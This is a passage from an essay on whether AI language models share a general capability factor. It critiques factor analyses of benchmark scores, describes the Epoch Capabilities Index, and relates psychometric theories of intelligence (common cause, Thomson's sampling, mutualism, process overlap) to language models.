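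His comparison on five benchmarks is more reliable because it has seven models in each period. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the same early period to 77% for models released between April and September 2024. These shares imply average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. If all the benchmarks correlate equally, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, so the 0.17 fall in average correlation could easily be due to chance.

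A real fall could also have other explanations. Krakauer argues that time trends can't have caused it because models within a period were released only months apart, but the first period lasted 13 months and the second six. At 34 points a year, the trend on MATH amounts to about 37 points over the first period and 17 over the second. The variance that a steady trend adds grows with the square of the time span, so the trend could have added almost five times as much variance in the first period.

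Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so more models were near the top of the scale, where correlations weaken. The 77% in the second period matches the 77% for all 19 models after removing the trend, which Krakauer takes as confirmation that both methods measure the same thing. But 12 of those 19 models come from other periods, so the match may be a coincidence.

He puts even more emphasis on a change in the factor's direction, meaning the weights of the five benchmarks in the first component. The direction turns by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, joins the sample, which is more than for any other model. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, where 1 would mean identical weights, so the factor barely changes. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the direction by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that the change comes mostly from one unusual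 model.

### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer also looked for group factors by subtracting the first component from the scores and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets the negative values as trade-offs that the general factor hides, where a gain in one ability comes with a loss in another.

The calculation produces an average close to −0.24 whatever the models are like. In his analysis, the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component. Subtracting an equally weighted component from a model's standardised scores amounts to subtracting the model's own average. For example, a model with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.8 has an average of 1.0, which leaves residuals of 0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and −0.2. The residuals add up to zero for every model.

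Since the sum is always zero, its variance is zero too. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. If the residuals on $K$ tests all have variance $s^2$ and their average correlation is $\bar r$, then

$$0 = Ks^2 + K(K-1)\,\bar r\, s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five tests this gives −0.25. Small differences in the weights and variances easily explain the gap between −0.25 and −0.24. Scores generated by one general factor plus independent noise would give the same average even without trade-offs.

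With four tests, the residual correlations are forced to average −0.33, so several of the six pairs of benchmarks would probably have negative correlations in both of two periods by arithmetic alone. This weakens another of Krakauer's arguments, that the trade-offs are genuine because four of the pairs were negative in both periods.

So only departures from the forced average of −0.25 can be evidence of group factors. MATH and GPQA had a residual correlation of +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of +0.53. With 19 models, both are more than three standard errors above −0.25, so they are unlikely to be chance. The strong negative correlations between these two pairs, such as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA, are weaker evidence than they seem, because with two of the ten correlations so high, the other eight have to average about −0.45 to keep the total the same.

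The same pairs stood out when Krakauer removed the time trend instead of the first component. GSM8K and HumanEval then correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA at 0.86, compared with 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA. This is better evidence of group factors because removing a trend doesn't force the remaining correlations to be negative on average.

Krakauer calls the two groups reasoning and execution, but they could equally be hard tests and easy tests. Later models scored close to the maximum on GSM8K and HumanEval but still differed widely on MATH and GPQA. Two tests that level off at the same point will correlate more strongly with each other than with tests that don't. Adding a hard programming test and an easy science test would help separate the two explanations. The residual correlation between the two reasoning tests also fell from +0.92 among the seven earlier models to +0.13 among the seven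 later ones.

### Removing model size

Kearns adjusted for size instead of date in his much larger sample of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 tasks, all from BBH. For each task, he fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from the resources used to build a model. He used the logistic curve from item response theory but replaced ability with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of parameters.

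Size accounted for as little as 12% of the variance on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle, and as much as 52% on Ruin Names, a task about humorous edits to names. Kearns then subtracted the scores predicted from size and correlated the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated, but most of the shared variance remained.

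He argues that ordinary factor analysis mistakes size for ability, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to prevent this. Each capability $f_k$ depends partly on size, and each task score depends on the capabilities:

$$f_k = w_k \log n + d_k \qquad\qquad z_j = \sum_k \ell_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the score on task $j$ after a transformation that undoes the S-shaped curve, $w_k$ is the effect of size on capability $k$, and $d_k$ is the part of the capability that size doesn't predict. The structure resembles a second-order hierarchy with measured size in place of the general factor. A small model can still have a high capability if $d_k$ is large. The program estimates five capabilities, which can correlate with one another.

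In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, compared with 72% for the largest factor in the raw scores. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for model size.

His own comparisons don't support this. Transforming the scores, without adjusting for size, had already lowered the largest factor's share to 41%, and the next two factors accounted for 37% and 14%. Adjusting for size as well changed almost nothing, so the transformation made the dominant factor disappear. Size also explained only 47% of the variance in the original dominant factor. The five capabilities can correlate, so the split doesn't rule out a general factor above them.

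Including model size improved the statistical model on information criteria, though the comparative fit index fell slightly, from 0.984 to 0.978. The improvement shows that size helps to predict scores, but not that the ability estimated without size was an artefact.

### Whether adjustment removes real ability

Release date and model size also reflect real progress. Developers build larger models because they expect them to be more capable, and later models benefit from better data and training methods. Adjusting for date and size removes everything they predict, including real differences in ability.

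Suppose a single real ability loads at 0.8 on every task, and differences in model size produce half of its variance. The tasks then correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. Removing the effect of size halves the variance in ability, so the covariance between two tasks falls from 0.64 to 0.32 and the variance of each task falls from 1 to 0.68. The remaining correlation is 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, close to the 0.48 that Kearns found. We would therefore expect his result if size raised a real general ability.

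Larger models could also score higher on both mathematics and coding without any shared ability being involved. A developer with a larger budget might train a bigger model and also buy better mathematics data and better coding data. Both scores would then rise with model size, but because of separate improvements. A shared ability could produce the same score matrix, so no statistical adjustment of the scores can distinguish the two explanations.

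Comparing models within a family partly separates the effect of size from differences between developers, because models in a family usually share much of their training data and methods. *CogBattery* reports that the first component correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.80 across all 54 models and at 0.84 within families. Differences between developers therefore can't explain the whole correlation, and size itself plausibly improves performance on many of the tasks.

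The general factor may be smaller than the adjusted figures, because an adjustment can leave other sources of inflation in place. Adjusting for size, for example, leaves differences in training data, and adjusting for release date leaves differences between large and small models released on the same day. Zhu's date adjustment lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error included no change. Zhu also cautions that the removed part contains real progress.

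Spearman's adjustment for age involved a similar choice. Children's growth in ability is real, but a psychologist who wants to know how children of the same age differ has to adjust for it. In the two-generation example, both correlations are correct, 0.93 for the mixed population and 0.3 within each generation.

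## What a single capability score predicts and what it misses

If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, one number per model should capture much of what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI publishes and updates one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Joining benchmarks that few models share

An index has to compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make this comparison with the logistic curve from item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single question. They predict a model's score as $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ the benchmark's slope and $\sigma$ the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score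 50%.

Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make it possible to compare models tested on only one of them. Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it 2 units above A, and 27% on the new one, which puts the new benchmark's difficulty 1 unit above B. Model C was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, so it is 3 units above A. A comparison that relies on a single link is fragile. If the new benchmark's slope were 2, B would be only half a unit below its difficulty, and C's lead over A would shrink to 2.5 units.

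Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. They therefore set Winogrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

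The curve assumes a single ability, so the evidence for one dimension has to come from how well the scale reproduces the scores. The scale explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative.

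### Recent values and what they predict

Epoch AI gives these values, calculated from data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151 to 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

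The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models not trained to do this, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is the top of the 90% prediction interval from the September trend line, which gives 168 for that week, with a range of 164 to 174.

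Gaps of a point or two between leading models mean little, because the interval around each score extends about 3 points either way and scores shift whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new results. For example, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports 166.

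The index also predicts a model's time horizon, a measure that is not among the benchmarks it combines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizon as how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the others. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for 18 single benchmarks. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but on only about ten models. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to improve the prediction, but capability and time horizon both rise with release date, and that shared trend alone would produce a good part of the fit.

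Even if a capability score correctly predicts which model is best at a kind of work, that model may not be good enough at it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Epoch AI warns that the index can also be misleading for specialised models. Two models of similar size came out on 2 November 2023. Yi-34B, a general model, has an index of 117, while DeepSeek Coder 33B, trained for programming, has 96. To show such differences, Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A mathematics index of 160 means that a model does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160.

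A model that leads overall can trail on one of the separate indices. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

### What remains after the first component

Differences like this might be scattered and unrelated, or they might form a second dimension. Ho and colleagues found hints of a pattern in the scores their curve predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

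Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* follows up with a principal component analysis of the index's data, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. All the benchmarks that dominated the first component had positive weights. The component explained about half the variance, far below the 80 to 90% in several earlier studies. The benchmarks here are more varied, covering computer use, video and games as well as written questions.

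The second component contrasts these benchmarks:

| Higher end | Weight | Lower end | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company (simulated office work) | 0.42 | VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |
| OSUniverse (operating a computer) | 0.37 | VPCT (predicting motion from pictures) | −0.28 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 0.35 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | −0.26 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 | | |

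The analyst first interpreted this component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague suggested that it simply reflected whether a model was Claude, which led to the name "Claudiness". The five models with the highest scores were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models.

A low score on this component does not mean that a model is weak, just as a low score on a bifactor group factor does not. GPT-5 had the lowest score, although it was among the most capable models in the data.

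The evidence that the second component is real is mixed. In a parallel analysis, it was about as large as the upper limit for random data of the same shape. That limit is strict when the first component is large, so a real second dimension could easily fall below it. But Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If those models often came from the same developer, this would make each developer's models look more alike than they are and strengthen a component that separates developers. The pattern agrees with Ho and colleagues' residuals, but both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores, so the pattern has been found in only one dataset.

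### One index against several factors

Zhu asked a narrower question about a different leaderboard, which was whether some newer benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something a general index doesn't. They deserve their own column only if they do. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks were of this economic kind. GDPval ranks models by how often judges prefer their work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks; τ³-Banking requires models to change bank accounts according to a written policy; and τ²-Bench tests how well models use software tools while talking to a simulated customer.

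Three of the economic benchmarks are rarely run. Only 103 of the 421 model configurations had scores on all three, and the analysis covers the 96 with complete scores. Before the analysis, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, the second in two parts, with numerical thresholds.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, met |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%, met |
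| Date adjustment weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor | Retained factor on which all four load at least 0.40 | Not met |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero, and most of the four improve | Error falls by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), met |

The fall in the first factor's share missed the threshold by 0.1 points, with an interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The data are therefore consistent with release date explaining anywhere from none to nearly half of the factor's dominance. Missing the threshold also depended on Zhu's departure from the original plan, which was to use one row per base model. Under that plan, the share fell by 24.1 points, enough to pass. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results.

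Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard but did not deposit it publicly until afterwards. The timestamps come from the computer used for the work, and the leaderboard was already public. Such a plan is better than none but weaker than one registered with an independent archive.

#### The structural test

To find out whether the economic benchmarks form a factor, Zhu removed the effect of release date and ran a parallel analysis, which kept one factor. With only one factor there was nothing for the economic benchmarks to separate into. Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration, and all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the first, at 0.84, 1.01, 0.54 and 0.50. (When factors correlate, a loading can exceed 1.)

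The label "economic factor" is still doubtful, because some other benchmarks loaded on this factor more strongly than two of the economic ones did. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, loaded at 0.69. The factor also correlated at 0.67 with another, on which physics problems loaded most strongly, so it is at best a moderately distinct group factor beneath a strong general one.

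#### The predictive test

The other test treats distinctiveness as a forecasting problem. It works as follows for GDPval:

1. Remove GDPval and split the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, extract three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and learn how the factor scores relate to GDPval.
3. Predict GDPval for the fifth group, whose results played no part in step 2.
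4. Repeat until every group has had a turn, then compare the errors with those from a plain average of the eleven benchmarks.

Zhu's main method was ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps the weights small. The plain average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. Prediction improved on all four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the improvement on τ²-Bench included zero.

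#### Why the tests disagree

A factor too small for parallel analysis to keep can still improve prediction. In the earlier example of two groups of six benchmarks, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and 0.7 between them, parallel analysis kept only one factor. The plain average of any eleven of these benchmarks explains 77% of the variance in the twelfth. Averaging each group separately and using both averages as predictors explains 88%.

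The structural and predictive tests can give different answers and both be right. The structural test checks whether a second factor is larger than chance would produce in 96 rows of data, and in Zhu's data it clearly wasn't. The predictive test checks only whether the extra information reduces errors, and it can detect a reduction of a few hundredths.

But the improvement isn't specific to economic work. Three factors also beat the average on seven of the eight other benchmarks, and by slightly more, 0.048 across all eight. Some of the improvement may come from having closely related benchmarks among the predictors. Terminal-Bench Hard is used to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1, and τ²-Bench is used to predict τ³-Banking. Zhu points out that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but didn't run it.

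The improvement also disappears with other statistical methods. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts models by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a factor score is above 0.5. Switching from the plain average to three factors increased the random forest's squared error by 0.23. It increased the error of gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, by 0.18. Both methods did worse with three factors on all four economic benchmarks, and their errors rose by much more than ridge regression's had fallen.

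The trees were already less accurate than ridge regression, and the factors made them worse, probably because a tree splits on one score at a time. A linear method can add the three factor scores back into something like a total, but a tree has to approximate that total in many small steps, and it had fewer than 80 configurations to learn from. The first factor explained only 11% of the variance, which suggests that general ability was spread over all three scores. If so, we can infer little from the reversal about how many abilities there are. It does show that the evidence for extra dimensions depends on linear methods.

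Zhu recommends that benchmark developers run both tests. A benchmark that passes both adds a new ability to the set. One that passes only the predictive test shares some structure with the others beyond the general index. One that passes neither just measures general progress again.

That last reading could be wrong, because a benchmark would also fail both tests if it were the only one measuring a separate ability, like the single vision benchmark in the earlier example. Zhu therefore says that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion, such as performance at real work. The first good metacognition benchmark on a leaderboard, for example, would need one.

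### Adding people to the scale

All of these analyses compare AI models only with one another. A single index cannot rank people and models together, because their order depends on the test. In ARC-AGI, a test-taker works out the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Most people do this almost perfectly, but many models have done poorly. The order reverses on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Educated people without the relevant training score 22% on its Diamond set, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best models score about 95%.

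On a one-number scale, whoever has the higher capability should score higher on every benchmark, as long as all the slopes are positive. If a person beats a model on ARC-AGI but the model beats the person on GPQA, each would have to be higher on the scale than the other, which is impossible whatever difficulties we assign to the benchmarks. The difficulty of a benchmark therefore depends on who is taking the test as well as on its questions.

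In 2026 researchers extended the index to deal with this. They gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one and each benchmark four weights, so that a strong ability can make up for a weak one. People entered the data as nine groups, from the average person to committees of experts. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them:

- fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and similar puzzles)
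- scientific knowledge and reasoning (GPQA, FrontierMath and questions on chemistry and biology)
- agentic capabilities (long software and freelance tasks)
- legacy question answering (older benchmarks such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ)

In data up to late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and roughly matched a skilled generalist in agentic work. On the fluid axis, they were probably above the average person and below the experts. The leading score on the general index has since risen from 162 to 174, so the best current models are probably higher on at least some of these axes.

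The four axes predict left-out scores much better than a single axis does, but they depend on strong assumptions. Only 6% of the cells held a score, and without further constraints, repeated runs of the program produced different axes. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and set the program to favor solutions in which each new model in a family improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on the fluid axis.

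The legacy axis seems to reflect when benchmarks were used more than what ability they measure. Its most typical benchmarks have no scores for models released after mid-2024, so it partly separates old tests from new ones. The study also can't show that four factors exist among AI models alone, because its sample included people. Combining two different kinds of test-taker can require several factors even if one factor describes almost all the differences within each group. In that case, a general factor among language models would poorly predict how they compare with people.

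### Whether the index has a unit

Even where a single ranking works, the distances on the scale may not mean anything. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, disputes this. It argues that a point of AI capability has no fixed size, whereas each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warmth.

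The distances between models on a capability scale depend partly on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark score. With a logistic curve, the distance between models scoring 50% and 99% on a benchmark is 2.3 times the distance between models scoring 50% and 88%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which might fit the scores about as well, the ratio is 2.0. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models, because any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps that order would fit equally well.

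The essay concedes that changing the curve would make little visible difference, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. It gives more weight to how benchmarks and models develop together. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models, and from 2024 they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In the index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. A change in the tests may therefore partly explain why scores have since risen by 14 points a year, up from 6. The essay calls its evidence for this far from conclusive.

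The apparent size of an advance can depend heavily on the measure used. Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5 on the index, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's time horizon for the same two models rose from 293 minutes to 719. Taken literally, that increase in minutes means the update added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. The two measures put the models in the same order and are closely related, since Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. They differ only in the size of the step, and more benchmark scores could not settle which size is right.

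The problem also affects the general factor, because ordinary correlations depend on the scale of the scores. Rank correlations avoid it because they depend only on the order of the models. When Zhu repeated the factor analysis with rank correlations, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 94.5%. In these data, at least, one factor dominates even without a unit of capability, though its exact share of the variance depends on the scale used.

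## What could cause a general factor in AI systems

Very different causes could produce the same general factor. Kovacs and Conway (2016) illustrate the problem in *Process Overlap Theory* with the example of a man called John. Correlations between people support the claim that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably also do better than most on mental rotation. But they can't establish that John used his general intelligence to answer both tests, because that is a claim about what happens in his head.

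The same scores can fit models with opposite directions of causation. In a reflective model, the unobserved variable causes the scores, much as a room's temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. In a formative model, the variable is an index made from the measurements. Socioeconomic status is an example, since a pay rise increases a person's status but higher status doesn't cause the pay rise. Kovacs and Conway treat g as formative and the narrower abilities beneath it as reflective.

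### A common cause

Spearman attributed the correlations to one function that all intellectual activity shares. He later described it as "mental energy" that a person can apply to any task, according to Jensen's encyclopedia entry *General Intelligence Factor*. Spearman accepted that he could define g only "by site rather than by nature", meaning that he could identify the tests that measured it best but couldn't say what it was.

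Later researchers proposed physical causes of g, such as the speed of mental operations or the efficiency of nerve transmission, but none explains much of its variance. The condition of the brain's white matter, which Kovacs and Conway consider a promising candidate, explains about 10%.

They also cite evidence that people don't use one ability for everything. Brain damage can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse. Average scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. This is good evidence against a single faculty that people use for every task, but weaker evidence against a property of the whole brain, such as speed, because a local injury could leave the rest of the brain just as fast.

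### Many small processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that g could appear without any common cause. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), he describes how he and his students imitated ten tests in a class of 36 boys by throwing 145 dice 36 times. A boy's score on a test was the total of certain dice. Of the dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five of the ten tests.

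The scores nevertheless passed Spearman's check for a single general factor. Thomson calculated that the expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a true one-factor set, so an experimenter would need to test more than 1,000 boys to tell the two apart. He had chosen the overlaps deliberately, and he concluded only that Spearman's method could not settle whether general ability existed.

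Thomson later left the overlaps to chance. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), he imagines a mind with $N$ processes, which he calls bonds. Each person has some of these bonds, and having one is unrelated to having another. A test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the number of selected bonds the person has.

Suppose one test uses a fraction $p$ of the bonds and another uses a fraction $q$. If each bond contributes a variance of 1, the scores have variances of $pN$ and $qN$. Any bond in the first test has a chance $q$ of also being in the second, so the tests share $pqN$ bonds on average, and this is also their covariance. The expected correlation is therefore

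$$r = \frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}} = \sqrt{pq}$$

This equals $\sqrt{p} \times \sqrt{q}$, the product of two loadings. The tests therefore correlate as if one factor caused all their correlations, and a test that uses a fraction $p$ of the bonds has a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on that factor. In Thomson's example, four tests use 90, 72, 54 and 36 of 108 bonds, so their loadings are 0.91, 0.82, 0.71 and 0.58. The first two tests share 60 bonds on average and correlate at $60/\sqrt{90 \times 72} = 0.75$.

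A general factor can appear even if no single bond is used in every test. If 20 tests each used a random half of the pool, a given bond would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being used in all 20. Every pair of tests would still correlate at about 0.5, and one factor would account for half the variance, roughly as in human intelligence tests.

The actual correlations scatter around this value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)/(N-1)}$. For two tests that each use half the pool, this is 0.15 with 12 bonds and 0.005 with 10,000. A large pool with no organisation therefore produces an almost perfect single factor. Thomson concluded that a single factor would show that the mind has "hardly any structure", and that group factors are the real evidence of structure.

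Spearman objected that high correlations would require each test to use most of the mind. If two tests use equal fractions of the pool, their correlation equals that fraction. The average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among language-model tests would then imply that each test used 73% of the pool. Thomson replied that similar tests may draw on the same sub-pool, or region of the mind. This is plausible for Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, which were all written.

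*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) argues that bonds are just general ability cut into pieces, since any bond can contribute to any test. The algebra partly supports this. A person's total number of bonds correlates with each test at $\sqrt{p}$, which is exactly that test's loading, and the tests are uncorrelated on average among people with the same total. The total therefore behaves as g, but it is an index rather than a further cause, because it has no effect beyond those of the individual bonds. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explains how a mind would select the right bonds and combine their results, and this objection is harder to answer.

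Test scores can't settle the dispute. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical method can distinguish sampling from a common cause.

### Abilities that help one another grow

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a developmental explanation, called mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading enlarges the child's vocabulary. When growth ends, the level of ability $i$ in the model is

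$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level it would reach without help and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. The values of $K$ can be completely independent.

Suppose two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.3. Solving the two equations gives $x_1 = (K_1 + 0.3K_2)/0.91$ and $x_2 = (K_2 + 0.3K_1)/0.91$. Each ability depends on both values of $K$, so if these vary independently and by the same amount, the abilities correlate at 0.55. When there are many abilities, much weaker help can produce correlations this high. With 12 abilities, a strength of 0.07 between every pair gives correlations of 0.63.

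### Processes that most tests need

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles Thomson's, except that the overlap isn't random. They argue that most tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Each test also needs processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones.

A person has to succeed in every domain that a question involves. The probability of a correct answer is

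$$P = \prod_{l} \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_l}}, \qquad s_l = \sum_m a_l(\theta_{lm} - b_l)$$

where $\theta_{lm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, and $a_l$ and $b_l$ are the question's discrimination and difficulty in that domain. Strengths can make up for weaknesses within a domain, because the terms add up, but not across domains, because the probabilities multiply.

For example, suppose one person has a 90% chance of handling the verbal part of a question and another has a 50% chance. If both have a 90% chance of handling the executive part, they will answer correctly 81% and 45% of the time. If both have only a 30% chance on the executive part, they will do so 27% and 15% of the time. Poor executive processes therefore shrink the score differences caused by verbal ability, and by spatial ability on other tests. So the theory predicts that tests correlate more strongly among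 less able people, as researchers have found.

Process overlap also fits evidence about memory. Working memory tasks, in which people must remember items while doing something else, correlate with intelligence at up to 0.80, while the correlations for simpler mental tasks rarely exceed 0.30. Kovacs and Conway's model leaves room for causes other than process overlap, including mutualism.

### Counterparts in AI

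Each explanation has a plausible counterpart in language models. A general factor in AI systems could also arise because developers improve many skills separately but at the same time. The table gives the simplest predictions for an experiment that trains one skill or disrupts one part of a network.

| Explanation | Possible counterpart in AI | Training one skill | Disrupting one part |
|---|---|---|---|
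| Common cause | Training compute and model size | Improves only that skill | Lowers all scores in line with their loadings, if the part carries g |
| Sampling | Facts and procedures learned from shared text | Improves other tests in proportion to overlap | Lowers only the tests that use that part |
| Mutualism | Skills that help a model learn other skills | Improves other skills after further training | Spreads to other skills only if training resumes |
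| Process overlap | Following instructions, keeping track of context, checking work | Improves most tests only if most tests need that skill | Lowers most scores if that part supports a shared skill |
| Developers' choices | Separate training for every major benchmark | Improves only that skill | Lowers only the tests that use that part |

Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is the obvious candidate for a common cause. Larger models score higher on g, and a developer who increases compute can expect a model to get better at predicting almost every kind of text. But the model could be gaining millions of separate facts and procedures, in which case compute would raise g by enlarging Thomson's pool. The common-cause explanation and Thomson's would then describe different stages of the same process.

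Broad post-training, in which developers train a model on many kinds of task after it has learned from text, could also raise scores on many benchmarks in two ways. It might improve a few skills that most tasks need, as in process overlap, or it might improve many unrelated skills at once. Only improvements in shared skills would carry over to tasks that the developers left out.

Krakauer instead suggests that a general factor would reflect a real mechanism if it came from the models' shared architecture and training objective, but would be merely statistical if it came from shared training text or from later models being better. However, something that all models share equally can't explain why they differ. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a puzzle with coloured shapes. Solving it requires colour vision, but among people with normal sight, differences in colour vision explain almost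 none of the differences in scores. Similarly, a common architecture may help explain why language models can do so many tasks, but not why some do them better. Shared training text helps explain those differences only because models learn different amounts from it.

Krakauer tests for a mechanism by checking whether the same benchmarks cluster together in different periods, and gets mixed results. Even perfectly stable clusters wouldn't show which mechanism is responsible, because any explanation in the table could produce them.

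Training experiments could be more informative, because the sampling explanation predicts how much a gain on one test should improve another. If training strengthens a random selection of the processes behind one test, a gain of one standard deviation on that test should bring a gain of $\sqrt{pq}$ standard deviations on the other, the same as the correlation between them. If two tests correlate at 0.7 across models but training on one barely improves the other, either the training affected processes that only that test uses or the sampling explanation is wrong.

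### What damage and training experiments show

In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) altered the feed-forward layers of five open models and measured the effects on 118 subtasks. These layers hold a large share of a language model's parameters in tables of numbers called weight matrices. Each matrix amplifies some patterns in its input more than others, and its singular values measure how much it amplifies each one.

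The researchers divided each singular value by the matrix's geometric mean, raised the result to the power $1+\alpha$ and multiplied it by the mean. A value four times the mean becomes 5.3 times the mean when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 3.0 times when it is −0.2. A positive $\alpha$ therefore increases the differences between patterns, and a negative one reduces them. The researchers did not train the models any further.

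The table shows average scores, in percent, for two of the models on four sets of subtasks. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and AGIEval uses questions from human entrance and qualification exams.

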